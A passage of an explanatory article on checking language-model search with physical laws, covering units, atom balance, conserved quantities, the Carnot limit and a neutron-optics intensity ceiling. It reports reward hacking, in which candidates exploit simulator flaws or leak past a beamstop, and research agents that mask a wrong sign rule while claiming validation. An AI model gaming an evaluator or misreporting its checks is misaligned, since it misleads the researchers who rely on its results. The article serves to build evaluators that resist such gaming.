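# Hard physical constraints as checks on what language-model search proposes

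## What is language-model search, and how does it arrive at claims that physics forbids?

Language-model search is a method of automated discovery in which a program asks a large language model for many candidate answers to one problem, scores each candidate, and builds its next requests on the ones that scored best. Candidates can be equations, device designs, software or written explanations. The part of the program that scores them, called the evaluator, is usually a simulator or a comparison with data. The method suits problems where a good answer is hard to write but easy to score, such as forecasting hospital admissions or finding a formula for a set of measurements.

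A candidate can score highly and still be physically impossible. If the evaluator doesn't track energy, a device that gives out more energy than it takes in can get the highest score. One remedy is to add rules that reject a candidate regardless of its score. Conservation laws are the obvious source of such rules because they are exact and usually take little computation to check.

### The search loop

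Google's Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA, is a clear example of the design. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published the work in May 2026. Its candidates are computer programs, and a run repeats four steps:

1. Propose. The language model receives a description of the task, the code of an earlier attempt and often a summary of some research idea from a paper or textbook. It returns a rewritten program.
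2. Evaluate. The system runs the new program in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and records a score, for instance the error of its forecasts.
3. Select. The new program joins a tree of all attempts so far. A search rule picks the attempt to extend next, balancing exploitation (go on with what scores well) against exploration (try branches that have had little attention).
4. Propose again, starting from the attempt that the rule picked.

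On 16 Kaggle data-science contests, ERA's tree search ranked well above a single call to the model, and also above the best of 1,000 calls. Aygün and colleagues attribute this to the variety of candidates in the tree, which lets the program go back to another line of rewrites when one stops improving. Scores tend to rise in jumps. In a genomics task, the idea behind the winning method first appeared at attempt 429. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) describes a search as covering thousands of options.

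*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), traces the loop back to earlier systems. The Robot Scientist of 2004 already cycled through hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics, without a language model. Eureka (2023) had a language model write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train other systems, and kept those that measurably improved the training. FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025) applied the same pattern to mathematics and algorithms. AIDE combined code-writing models with tree search, and *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) extended that combination to multi-stage research projects. Much of the early success came in areas where the score measures the goal itself, as when the goal is to construct a larger mathematical object of a given kind and the score is its size. In physics, the score is usually a proxy for how a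 real object would behave, and a proposal can score well even if the real object would behave differently.

### Conservation laws and constraints

A closed system is one that nothing enters or leaves, as is nearly true of a sealed, perfectly insulated flask. Under a conservation law, some total in a closed system, such as the energy, the electric charge or the number of atoms of each element, stays constant whatever happens inside. If a sheet of paper burns in a sealed jar, the paper disappears but every carbon atom is still in the jar. Most devices of interest are open, so applying the law to them means accounting for what enters and leaves. A solar panel, for example, cannot deliver more energy than it receives as light.

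A search program can enforce such a law in two ways. One is a soft constraint, which lowers the score of a candidate that breaks the law. The search ranks candidates by *s* − λ*v*, where *s* is the raw score, *v* is the size of the violation and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a physically possible design scores 80, and an impossible one scores 100 with a violation of 5. With λ = 3, the impossible design ends at 85 and ranks first. With λ = 5, it ends at 75 and ranks second, but a variant with the same violation and a raw score of 110 would end at 85 and rank first again. If raw scores have no upper limit, a fixed penalty can't reliably keep impossible designs from ranking first.

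A candidate that violates a hard constraint is ineligible, whatever its score. Graders of research sometimes apply the same rule. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, sets a submission's whole score to zero if it fails even one numerical test or essential criterion.

A simulator is a program that calculates how something would behave, so that nobody has to build it. Simulators always simplify by dividing time into steps and space into cells, and by leaving out effects that their programmers thought unimportant.

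Any check can err in two ways. A false accept keeps a physically wrong candidate in the search, and a false reject discards a correct one, possibly the discovery that the search was meant to find.

### Three sources of invalid claims

Some invalid claims arise because the model makes a physics error. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a projectile that explodes in flight. The centre of mass of the fragments follows a simple path while all of them are in the air. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol misapplied this correct principle to the places where the fragments landed, in all four of its attempts. The fragments can land at different times, so their landing places do not describe the system at any one moment.

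Other physically impossible claims come from fitting formulas to data. In symbolic regression, the automatic search for a formula that matches data, several formulas may match equally well, and some of them may be impossible. Suppose a pendulum swinging in air is measured for a few seconds, with noise larger than the small loss of energy to friction. A formula with slight friction fits the measurements, but so does one with slight negative friction, in which the pendulum swings higher and higher with nothing driving it. The data cannot distinguish the two, so the search can return the impossible formula even if the model's earlier output contained no false claims about physics. Ding and colleagues make the general point that a good fit supports only an equation's predictions. It does not show that the equation is the true law rather than one of many expressions consistent with the sample.

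The remaining source of physically impossible claims is the evaluator. A candidate can score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring code, which researchers call reward hacking. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a search for solar-panel shapes in which the first top scores came from exploiting the simulator.

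A language model that is better at physics will make fewer physics errors, but it will not remove noise from the data or repair the simulator. A stronger search may even find these flaws sooner, since it explores more of what the evaluator rewards.

### How often current models get physics wrong

GPT-5.6-Sol rarely gets physics questions wrong when they have a definite answer, though for some time published benchmarks suggested otherwise. It scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, and 47% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Ansari and colleagues asked faculty and graduate researchers to review the apparent failures in their own subfields. For four of the six benchmarks, these experts examined the 250 questions on which the graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol in a separate set of runs. The question or reference answer was defective in 143 cases, the grader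 had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model was wrong in the remaining 12. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same number. Including the other two benchmarks, which were reviewed by a different procedure, the model was wrong on 19 of 308 questions.

Twelve in 250 is the share of real errors among rejected answers, and does not directly measure how often the model fails. The corrected scores are the better guide to that. On the repaired or retained questions, a single attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol was right 79% to 95% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Not all of the failures are bad physics. In one case the model found the three correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors.

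Newer models do better. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each typically about a day's work or less for a leading expert in the area. With web search and computing tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 at an average cost under three dollars, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Three other models, two of them with open weights, solved between 21 and 34. Astra's score was lower at first. According to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), the organisers showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and its answer identified subtle mistakes in those solutions. The contributors agreed and corrected them.

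The one problem that no model solved asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues concede that its solution exploits the terms of the question, so it is weak evidence of a general gap in ability. Still, symbolic regression also works back from a curve to an equation. The sample is also small, with one run per agent on each track, so a single failure in 50 is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

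You et al. tested agents on open-ended research. They had 42 physicists turn their own past projects into 56 tasks, and each agent had to plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 46 of 168 runs. Reviewers read all 168 runs of GPT-6 Astra and labelled what had gone wrong. They marked 26 runs (about 15%) as containing wrong physics, though three of these passed. Weak rigour was much more common, appearing in 48% of the runs first recorded as failures. In a typical case, the agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the test could not fail. In a task on how polymers scatter radiation, the agents kept an incorrect sign rule, tuned other parameters to compensate and claimed validation, though their own appendices recorded the unresolved problem.

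The measured rates run from about 2% on well-posed calculations to about 15% in whole research projects. None of them measures how often candidates in a search break a conservation law. The conditions also differ, because a model in a search is prompted for a higher score rather than for the right answer to an exam question.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

Suppose only 0.5% of candidates are physically invalid, a lower rate than in any of those studies. Someone who requests one candidate then has a 0.5% chance of getting an invalid one, but a search generates many and reports the best. If invalid candidates outscore every valid design, because they get energy from nothing or exploit a flaw in the simulator, the search will report an invalid candidate whenever it generates at least one.

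The probability follows from simple counting. Each candidate is valid with probability 0.995. If candidates are independent, all 200 in a run are valid with probability 0.995^200, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one invalid candidate is therefore

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. Two hundred is a realistic number; Brenner and colleagues used runs of that length. In general the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* for a share *p* of invalid candidates and a run of *N*.

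| Share of invalid candidates | 200 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 5,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 10% | 39% |

If a model errs a fifth as often but the search runs five times longer, the chance of at least one error stays about the same, which is why two entries are 63%.

Both assumptions are questionable. Not every invalid candidate scores highest, and many score poorly. If only one invalid candidate in ten beats the best valid one, the effective share falls to 0.05% and the chance over 200 candidates to about 10%. Candidates are also not independent, because most candidates in a tree search are rewrites of earlier ones. Before any invalid candidate has scored well, this dependence can lower the risk, because errors cluster and a run may miss them altogether. Once one has scored well, dependence raises the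 risk, because the selection rule favours that candidate as a parent, its descendants inherit the flaw, and the share of invalid candidates climbs far above where it began. The 63% illustrates how selection multiplies a small rate and is not a forecast for a particular system.

If 0.5% of a search's candidates are invalid, a hard-constraint check that catches 99 of every 100 of them cuts the share that gets through to 0.005%. The chance that at least one survives a run of 200 candidates falls from 63% to 1%. These figures assume that the check misses invalid candidates at random. If the misses all share one loophole, the search can converge on candidates that exploit it.

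### Conservation checks among other kinds of verification

Proof, experiment and comparison with data can also test a candidate. Ding and colleagues arrange such checks in eight tiers, according to how far a pass guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is for a wrong claim to pass.

| Tier | Kind of check | What a pass can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof, checked by a proof assistant | Whether the formal statement matches the intended claim |
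| II | Executable tests, held-out data, consistency of units | Whether a formula that predicts well is the true law |
| III | Simulators, physical instruments, conservation laws | Whether a right number came from a wrong mechanism |
| IV | Citations and sources | Whether the source supports the conclusion |
| V | Learned verifiers and stand-in rewards | Whether the candidate has fooled the verifier |
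| VI | Human experts | Whether the expert saw the part that matters |
| VII | Agreement among AI agents | Whether they share the same mistake |
| VIII | The model's own judgement | Nearly everything |

The held-out data in the second tier are measurements not used in the search's fitting. They expose a formula that fits only the sample it was fitted to, but they don't expose the pendulum with negative friction if they are as short and noisy as the fitting data.

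The third tier groups checks that behave quite differently. An experiment tests a candidate directly against the world, but it is slow and misses whatever the instruments do not measure. A simulator is faster and returns a graded score that can guide the next proposal, but it relies on simplifications. A conservation law can only rule candidates out. A candidate that clearly breaks a law that applies to it is wrong, whatever other evidence supports it, while one that obeys the law has passed only one test among many. This makes the check almost useless for ranking good candidates, but it is what the search needs to keep impossible ones out of first place, and it takes far fewer resources than an experiment.

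Ding and colleagues also warn against giving a whole system one grade, because each check covers only the claim it tested. For example, follow-up observations may confirm an automated observatory's choice of targets while its reading of a spectrum goes untested. The warning matters for learned surrogates, which are neural networks that imitate a simulator with less computation. If its designers never built in a conservation law, such a network can assign high confidence to a weather field that violates it. The confidence figure wouldn't reveal the violation, but a separate calculation of the totals would.

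## How is a physical law turned into a check that a program can run?

A program checks a candidate against a physical law by calculating a number from the candidate and comparing it with what the law allows. For most laws, the number is a residual, the amount by which the candidate fails to satisfy an equation that should hold exactly. For example, if a proposed reaction starts with four hydrogen atoms and ends with two, its hydrogen residual is −2. Other laws set an upper limit, and the program calculates whether the candidate exceeds it. A hard constraint written this way as explicit algebra or code, rather than learned from examples, is called a symbolic check.

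A search could instead ask a language model whether each candidate makes sense. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a symbolic regression search, one that used fixed numerical criteria to decide which equations to keep and one that used a language model. On 74 textbook physics equations, the fixed criteria gave slightly more accurate results that varied much less from run to run. The model did badly at choosing between formulas for an oscillator, which Xie and colleagues attributed to its insensitivity to small numerical differences. The fixed criteria measured the quality of the equations rather than their agreement with physical laws, so this is only indirect support for physical checks written as code. Still, code has the advantage that it gives the same result for the same candidate every time.

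### Units

The simplest check compares units. A program can store the dimensions of a quantity as a list of exponents, here in the order mass, length, time. A speed is a length divided by a time, so its list is (0, 1, −1). An energy is (1, 2, −2). Baig and Gillani (2026), in *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations*, use five exponents, adding temperature and electric current. Their system, SymLang, has a language model propose equations under rules like these:

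- To multiply two quantities, add their lists. To divide, subtract.
- To add two quantities, or to set them equal, their lists must match.
- The argument of a sine must be a pure number, with a list of zeros. The same goes for exponentials and logarithms.

The period of a pendulum is 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is its length and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. The exponents of mass, length and time are (0, 1, 0) for *L* and (0, 1, −2) for *g*, so *L*/*g* has (0, 0, 2). The square root halves these to (0, 0, 1), which is a time, so the formula passes. A candidate with *g*/*L* under the root gives (0, 0, −1), which is a frequency, so it fails.

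SymLang's rules for units and symmetries remove 71.3% of possible expressions on average before the program fits any constants, and the unit rules account for most of that. *DISCOVER* (2026) describes a search that checks units with pint, an existing software library. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) uses units to prune candidates at both stages of its search.

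Even a rule this simple can reject correct formulas or accept wrong ones, depending on how it is coded. SymLang allows fractional powers only for pure numbers. It rescales its variables to pure numbers beforehand, but in a program that kept metres and seconds, the same rule would reject the correct pendulum formula, which takes the square root of *L*/*g*, because *L*/*g* has units. Storing the exponents as fractions avoids the problem. If the program lets a fitted constant *a* have any units, the wrong formula *aL* for the period will pass, because *a* can be in seconds per metre. The check can rule out such formulas only if somebody fixes the units of the constants in advance.

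Somebody also has to supply the units of the variables. The equation search in *Deliberate Evolution* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) filters out inconsistent combinations only when the problem includes unit information. The workflow in *AI Buckingham* (2026) marks each quantity's unit assignment as passed, in conflict or uncertain. A symbolic tool then arranges the unit exponents from the accepted assignments in a matrix and calculates every independent way to combine the quantities into a dimensionless number. This calculation is exact, but its result would be wrong if an incorrect assignment had been accepted.

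A unit check cannot detect a wrong pure number or a wrong sign, because neither changes the exponents of the units. It would miss 2π replaced by 6, or friction replaced by the negative friction in the earlier pendulum example.

### Balance

To check that a chemical reaction conserves atoms, a program builds a matrix with a row for each element and a column for each substance, and each entry is the number of atoms of that element in one molecule. For the burning of methane the matrix *M* is:

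| | CH₄ | O₂ | CO₂ | H₂O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hydrogen | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The candidate reaction is a list *n* of coefficients, negative for what the reaction consumes and positive for what it produces. It is balanced if *Mn* = 0, that is, if the entries in each row of *M*, multiplied by their matching coefficients, add up to zero.

The correct reaction, CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O, has *n* = (−1, −2, 1, 2). Carbon gives −1 + 1 = 0, hydrogen gives −4 + 4 = 0 and oxygen gives −4 + 2 + 2 = 0. Without the coefficients of 2, the reaction becomes CH₄ + O₂ → CO₂ + H₂O, with *n* = (−1, −1, 1, 1). Carbon still balances, but hydrogen gives −4 + 2 = −2 and oxygen gives −2 + 2 + 1 = 1, so two hydrogen atoms are lost and one oxygen atom is gained. A program can therefore use the residual to identify which elements are unbalanced, as well as to detect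 that the reaction is wrong.

Checking electric charge takes one more row. Without it, a reaction that turns Fe²⁺ into Fe³⁺ and produces nothing else would pass, since one iron atom goes in and one comes out. The charge row gives +1 instead of 0, which shows that an electron is missing. *Categorification of Chemical Reactions* (2026) implements both tests as short functions on whole numbers. Its code also won't compile if a programmer adds a substance without stating its formula and charge, so a forgotten entry can't cause an unnoticed error in the count.

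Common text notations for molecules leave most hydrogen atoms implicit, so an atom-balance check that counted only the written symbols would miss them. *CompleteRXN* (2026) presents a program that fills in missing molecules in reaction records. The program's balance rule covers the types of atom that the records represent explicitly.

Checking a given reaction takes little computation. *On the realizability of abstract reaction networks with real molecules and reactions* (2026) proves that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the input, even for a whole network of reactions. Finding every balanced reaction among a set of substances is harder. These reactions form the null space of *M*, which for these four substances contains only multiples of the methane reaction. *An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* (2026) uses the null space to build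 models in which every possible change is balanced.

### Conserved quantities

Many candidates are equations of motion, which give the rate of change of a system's state. Write the state as *x* and the equations as d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*). Suppose some quantity *I*(*x*), such as the energy, should stay constant. By the chain rule its rate of change is

d*I*/d*t* = ∇*I* · *f*(*x*),

where ∇*I* lists how fast *I* changes with each part of the state. The quantity is conserved if this expression is identically zero, meaning zero for every possible state and not just for the measured ones. The program doesn't have to solve the equations of motion.

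Take a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, with position *x* and velocity *v*. Without friction the equations are d*x*/d*t* = *v* and d*v*/d*t* = −(*k*/*m*)*x*, and the energy is *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*². Then

d*E*/d*t* = *kx* · *v* + *mv* · (−*kx*/*m*) = *kxv* − *kxv* = 0,

and the candidate passes. Friction of strength *c* adds −(*c*/*m*)*v* to the second equation. The same calculation now leaves −*cv*², so the oscillator loses *cv*² of energy per second. With *c* = 0.5 kg/s and a speed of 2 m/s, that is 2 joules per second.

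The damped oscillator is physically real, but it isn't a closed system, because it loses energy as heat. If an oscillator has friction and no source of power, the test should require that its mechanical energy never rises. The pendulum with negative friction (*c* < 0) fails even this weaker test.

*FISolver* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the zero test in the other direction, starting from known equations of motion and having a small language model propose conserved quantities. SymPy, a free program for symbolic algebra, simplifies the derivative of each proposed quantity *V*, with the term ∂*V*/∂*t* added if *V* depends explicitly on time. A proposal counts as correct only if the result is zero. For one system of two long fractions, the model proposed *x*² + *y*, and the derivative simplified to zero. With 70 proposals per system, at least one passed for 63.7% of a set of hard problems.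 The equation solver in Mathematica, commercial software designed for a slightly different task, solved 23.3%.

The definition in that work also requires that *V* not be a constant. A constant such as the number 7 never changes, so it would pass the zero test for any equations.

Programmers don't always make this kind of law a hard constraint. SymLang enforces units strictly, but if a quantity looks nearly constant in the data, the program only adds a penalty for letting it vary. That is sensible when the data can't show whether the quantity is conserved or slowly lost to friction. Baig and Gillani report an average drift of 0.0031 in quantities that should be constant, against 0.187 for the closest competing method. The methods differ in other ways too, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

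### Inequalities

Some laws limit a quantity without fixing its value. A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest into something cold. According to *Cyclic machines in contact with thermal and athermal baths* (2026), no macroscopic heat engine can exceed the Carnot efficiency,

η ≤ 1 − *T*c/*T*h,

where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides. For microscopic engines running between two such temperatures, the limit applies to work and heat averaged over many cycles.

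Suppose a candidate engine runs between 600 K and 300 K with a claimed efficiency of 65%. The second law of thermodynamics limits its efficiency to 1 − 300/600 = 50%, so the program rejects it. A check on energy alone would miss the error, because an engine that takes in 1,000 joules of heat, delivers 650 as work and releases 350 as heat conserves energy. But the hot side loses 1,000/600 ≈ 1.67 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold side gains only 350/300 ≈ 1.17, so total entropy falls by 0.5 joules per kelvin each cycle, which the second law forbids. At 50% efficiency, the cold side would gain 500/300 ≈ 1.67 joules per kelvin, and total entropy would stay the same.

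The temperatures must be in kelvin. If a programmer entered them in degrees Celsius, as 327 and 27, the formula would give a limit of about 92%, and the impossible engine would pass.

### Exact algebra and tolerances

Some of these checks are exact, while others must allow for small errors. The tolerance is the largest residual or excess over a bound that a check accepts.

| Check | Exact if | Needs a tolerance if |
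|---|---|---|
| Units | the exponents are whole numbers or fractions | never |
| Balance | the coefficients are whole numbers | the amounts come from a measurement or simulation |
| Conserved quantity | the equations contain only symbols and exact numbers | the program has fitted constants or simulated the motion |
| Inequality | both sides follow from the stated design | a measurement or simulation supplies either side |

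An exact test of energy conservation can reject a correct discovery because fitted constants are never quite right. Suppose a search correctly finds a frictionless oscillator with energy ½*v*² + *x*², but fits its equation as d*v*/d*t* = −1.9998*x*. The derivative of the energy is then 2*xv* − 1.9998*xv* = 0.0002*xv*, which isn't identically zero, so the equation fails over an error in the fourth decimal place. The program can instead accept small residuals, or replace the number with a symbol and test whether some value within the fitting error makes the residual zero everywhere.

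Even without fitted constants, exact algebra can fail to determine whether an expression equals zero. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no general procedure can decide this once expressions may combine certain ingredients, such as sines, exponentials and absolute values. Such procedures do exist for simpler classes of expression. In practice, a simplifier may run for a very long time or return a complicated expression that in fact equals zero. Zhong and colleagues set a limit of 300 seconds and counted a timeout as a failure. This keeps out wrong proposals but may discard a correct one that SymPy couldn't simplify in time.

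An alternative is to substitute random numbers for the symbols. If the residual is clearly different from zero at even one point, the expression isn't identically zero. If the residual is zero at many random points, the expression is very probably identically zero, but this isn't proof. *Emergent conservation in atmospheric chemical mechanisms* (2026) used a similar method in a survey of 35 reaction sets, because finding exact null spaces required too much computation for the larger sets. Ten trials with random reaction rates always gave the same answer.

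When a quantity is noisy, a tight tolerance rejects correct candidates that scored high by chance, while a loose one accepts any false claim that exceeds the physical limit by less than the tolerance. An instrument-design environment published in 2026 shows how one team chose a tolerance.

### From a law of optics to a ceiling on intensity

A neutron scattering instrument sends a beam of neutrons through a sample and records where they go, which reveals the structure of the material. Researchers design such instruments in McStas, a simulator that follows neutrons one by one, as rays, from the source to the detectors. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) has language-model agents design these instruments and includes a check on intensity.

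In two of the six task groups, the agent must deliver as many neutrons as possible, and the check sets an upper limit on the intensity. This limit holds because mirrors, pinholes and empty space can redirect neutrons but cannot increase their density in phase space.

Phase space represents position and direction together. For one dimension across the beam, each neutron is a point with its position *y* on one axis and its angle θ on the other. For small angles, a neutron that starts at (*y*, θ) is at (*y* + *L*θ, θ) after flying a distance *L*. This slants a rectangle of points into a parallelogram with the same base and height, so its area stays the same. A focusing element changes each angle by an amount that depends on position, which slants the shape along the other axis and also preserves its area. A flat mirror only flips the shape. The same neutrons always fill the same area, so their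 density stays constant. Absorption and imperfect reflection remove neutrons, which can only lower the density.

The general result is Liouville's theorem. For any system that obeys Hamilton's equations, with position *q*, momentum *p* and energy function *H*, the flow of points in phase space is d*q*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*q*. This flow spreads out at the rate ∂²*H*/∂*q*∂*p* − ∂²*H*/∂*p*∂*q* = 0, so the points move like an incompressible fluid. *Nested mirror optics for neutron extraction, transport, and focusing* (2022) treats this as the fundamental limit on neutron mirrors. A focusing guide can squeeze a beam from 4 cm to 2 cm, but the beam's angular spread then at least doubles, say from 0.5° to 1°. The limit applies to passive optics, which excludes devices that change the neutrons' energies. *Brightify* (2025) explains that the theorem applies between the source and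 the sample because neutrons there mostly fly freely or bounce elastically in guides.

This density is the brilliance of the beam, which is the number of neutrons per second per unit of area, solid angle (the range of directions) and wavelength. *A new method to find out the optimal neutron moderator size* (2023) states that the brilliance at the exit of a neutron transport system therefore cannot be larger than at its entrance.

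The ceiling follows in two steps. A detector accepts neutrons over an area *A*, a solid angle Ω and a range of wavelengths Δλ. The intensity *I* that it records is the brilliance *b* summed over everything it accepts:

*I* = ∫∫∫ *b* d*A* dΩ dλ.

Nowhere can *b* exceed the brilliance of the source, Φ. Replacing *b* by Φ can only increase the sum, so

*I* ≤ Φ*A*ΩΔλ.

In one of the guide tasks, the target area is 2 cm by 2 cm, so *A* = 4 cm². The detector accepts angles within ±0.5° in both directions, a square of 0.01745 by 0.01745 radians, so Ω ≈ 0.000305. The wavelengths run from 4.5 to 5.5 ångströms, so Δλ = 1. With a source brilliance of 1 in matching units, as in the guide template, the ceiling is about 0.00122 neutrons per second. The agent has to reach 0.001033, about 85% of the ceiling. The bound is useful for grading new designs because calculating it requires no reference design.

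### The margin and the counting noise

In the code, a design passes only if the detector recorded at least 500 neutrons, or events, and

*I* ≤ 1.10 × Φ*A*ΩΔλ.

A design that fails this stage keeps at most 0.5 points for having valid settings and running, whatever its intensity. Any design that passes gets at least 0.75.

Ding and Do calibrated the 1.10 margin on the guide tasks, where the best legitimate designs reached 0.93 to 0.99 of the bound. They then tested 56 extreme designs, with settings at the corners and edges of the permitted range or at random extremes. The check flagged none of them, and the highest reading was 1.016. The small excess over 1 came from an approximation in the simulated source and from random noise, not from the optics. Zero false flags in 56 designs is limited evidence by itself, since even in a random sample it would be compatible with a false-flag rate of about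 5%. The gap between 1.016 and 1.10 is more reassuring, because these designs were chosen to strain the check.

Before the 500-event requirement applied, a legitimate design was measured at 1.14 times the bound, with only 250 events reaching its detector. With ten times as many rays, the same design was measured at 0.99 times the bound.

Counting noise explains the difference. If neutrons arrive independently, a count of *N* typically fluctuates by about √*N*, or a fraction 1/√*N* of the total. For 250 events this is 1/√250 ≈ 6.3%, so the reading was 1.14 ± 0.07, and the later value is about two fluctuations lower. Ten times as many rays give about 2,500 events and a fluctuation of 1/√2,500 = 2%, so the later reading was 0.99 ± 0.02. A chance excess as large as the short run's should occur in one or two runs in a hundred.

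The same formula shows the effect of requiring a minimum number of events. The last column gives the chance that a design whose true value is 0.99 times the bound will measure above 1.10 times the bound.

| Expected events | Typical fluctuation | Chance of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.3% | about 4% |
| 500 | 4.5% | about 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | about 0.03% |
| 2,500 | 2.0% | less than one in a million |

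The real noise is somewhat larger, because simulated rays can carry unequal weights. At exactly 500 events, a search through 200 designs this close to the ceiling would still produce one or two false flags. Simulating more rays would remove them but take longer.

Selection makes the noise worse because a search favours the highest readings, which are disproportionately the lucky ones. When Ding and Do were setting their targets, they took the design with the best of 30 noisy evaluations and simulated it again with fresh random numbers. It fell below its own target, so they now re-verify any design that a search selects.

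### The leak past the beamstop

The other group of tasks with a bound is about small-angle neutron scattering. Two pinholes form a narrow beam, which hits a sample. The sample deflects a small share of the neutrons by small angles, and these neutrons are the signal. Most of the beam passes straight through, so an absorbing plate called a beamstop shields the detector from it. The agent sets the radii of the two pinholes, and its score is the intensity at the detector.

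Opening both pinholes as wide as possible solved 8 of 25 test tasks without any language model. In one of them, the intensity was 11,992 times the target. The beam had become wider than the beamstop, so unscattered neutrons leaked around it and counted as signal. Of the 35 designs that Ding and Do's optimizer had stored as the best available, 22 leaked in the same way.

The phase-space bound could not have stopped this. For these tasks it limits the intensity to what the second pinhole admits, where *A* is the area of that pinhole and Ω is the solid angle of the first pinhole as seen from it. Even if every neutron that passed through the pinholes leaked past the beamstop, the reading would only just reach the bound. A legitimate signal is far smaller, because the sample scatters few neutrons and spreads them over many directions. The agent can also raise the bound by widening the pinholes.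 *A* and Ω each grow with the square of a pinhole's radius, so widening both pinholes from 5 mm to 20 mm raises the bound by a factor of 256.

The neutrons in the leaking design obeyed the laws of physics, and the simulator calculated their paths correctly, but the score included neutrons it was not meant to count. Catching this error requires a rule about what the instrument is for. An upper limit on the width of the detector pattern had failed in an earlier calibration, because leaked neutrons pile up near the centre and make the pattern narrower. Ding and Do replaced it with both a lower and an upper limit, and for the generated tasks they added a geometric check that the direct beam fits inside the beamstop.

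Straight lines are enough for a check of this kind. If the pinholes have radii *r*₁ and *r*₂ and stand a distance *L* apart, the most slanted ray that gets through both lands

*r*₂ + (*r*₁ + *r*₂)*D*/*L*

from the axis at a distance *D* behind the second pinhole. With *L* and *D* both 3 m, pinholes of 5 mm give a beam 15 mm in radius, and pinholes of 20 mm give 60 mm. The program compares the result with the size of the beamstop before it simulates anything, so counting noise doesn't come into it.

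### Whether the bound has caught anything

Ding and Do report no case in which the phase-space bound itself caught an invalid design. The only result they describe that exceeded the margin is the false alarm at 250 events. A real violation would require an error in the simulator or the scoring code, because in the tasks with a bound, the agent adjusts two or three numbers in a fixed layout, and McStas moves the simulated neutrons by rules that already respect Liouville's theorem.

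The bound would catch such an error only if it pushed a design's intensity above 1.10 times the ceiling. Good designs on the guide tasks reach at least 93% of the ceiling, so an error that inflated their intensity by a fifth would be caught. The same kind of error could double the intensity of a design at half the ceiling, and the design would still pass.

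## Where in the search can a check act, and what does the choice change?

Ding and Do's checks run at different points in the search loop. Their program compares the beam with the beamstop before it simulates a design, but it can apply the intensity bound only afterwards, because the bound needs a detector reading. Many other checks, such as those on units or atoms, need only the candidate, so the programmer can choose among four positions for them.

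| Position | What happens to an invalid candidate | What the position guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Language of candidates | The model cannot write it | No candidate breaks the rule |
| Instructions or search plan | The model or search program is less likely to produce it | Instructions guarantee nothing; a plan excludes whatever it leaves out |
| Gate | The program discards it before scoring | No candidate that breaks the rule gets a score |
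| Penalty | The program scores it and subtracts points | Nothing, if the raw score can be high enough |

### Gates and instructions

A gate stands between the model and the evaluator. Suppose the model writes candidate *x* with probability *P*(*x*), and a share *p* of its proposals is valid. The candidates that pass the gate then follow the distribution

*P*(*x* | valid) = *P*(*x*)/*p* if *x* is valid, and 0 otherwise.

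The gate raises the probability of every valid candidate by the same factor, so a valid formula that the model wrote three times as often as another valid one remains three times as likely.

This method wastes proposals. Suppose each proposal is valid with probability *p*, and let *m* be the average number needed to get one valid candidate. The program always makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it has to start again, so *m* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/*p*. If a quarter of proposals are valid, the program needs four on average, but about 6% of the time the first ten all fail. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of attempts has no guaranteed limit.

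Wasted proposals matter little if a simulation takes much longer than a call to the language model. Pang and colleagues use a check that examines the structure of each proposed formula and rejects those with spurious dependencies.

Instructions to the model can reduce the number of proposals a gate needs to find each valid candidate. *SymbolicLM* (2026) puts unit rules like SymLang's in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. If such instructions raised the valid share from 20% to 80%, a gate would need an average of 1.25 proposals per valid candidate instead of 5. Without a gate, the 20% of proposals that are still invalid would get through.

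In *MadEvolve* (2026), a language-model search for better algorithms in cosmology, prompts worked best when they gave detailed physical background and let the model decide what to change. Specific suggestions about what to change made the results worse.

### Penalties

A penalty ranks candidates by *S* − λ*v*, the raw score minus the weighted violation. With λ = 1, an invalid candidate with *S* = 4.0 and *v* = 1 still beats a valid one that scores 2.3. The valid candidate wins only if

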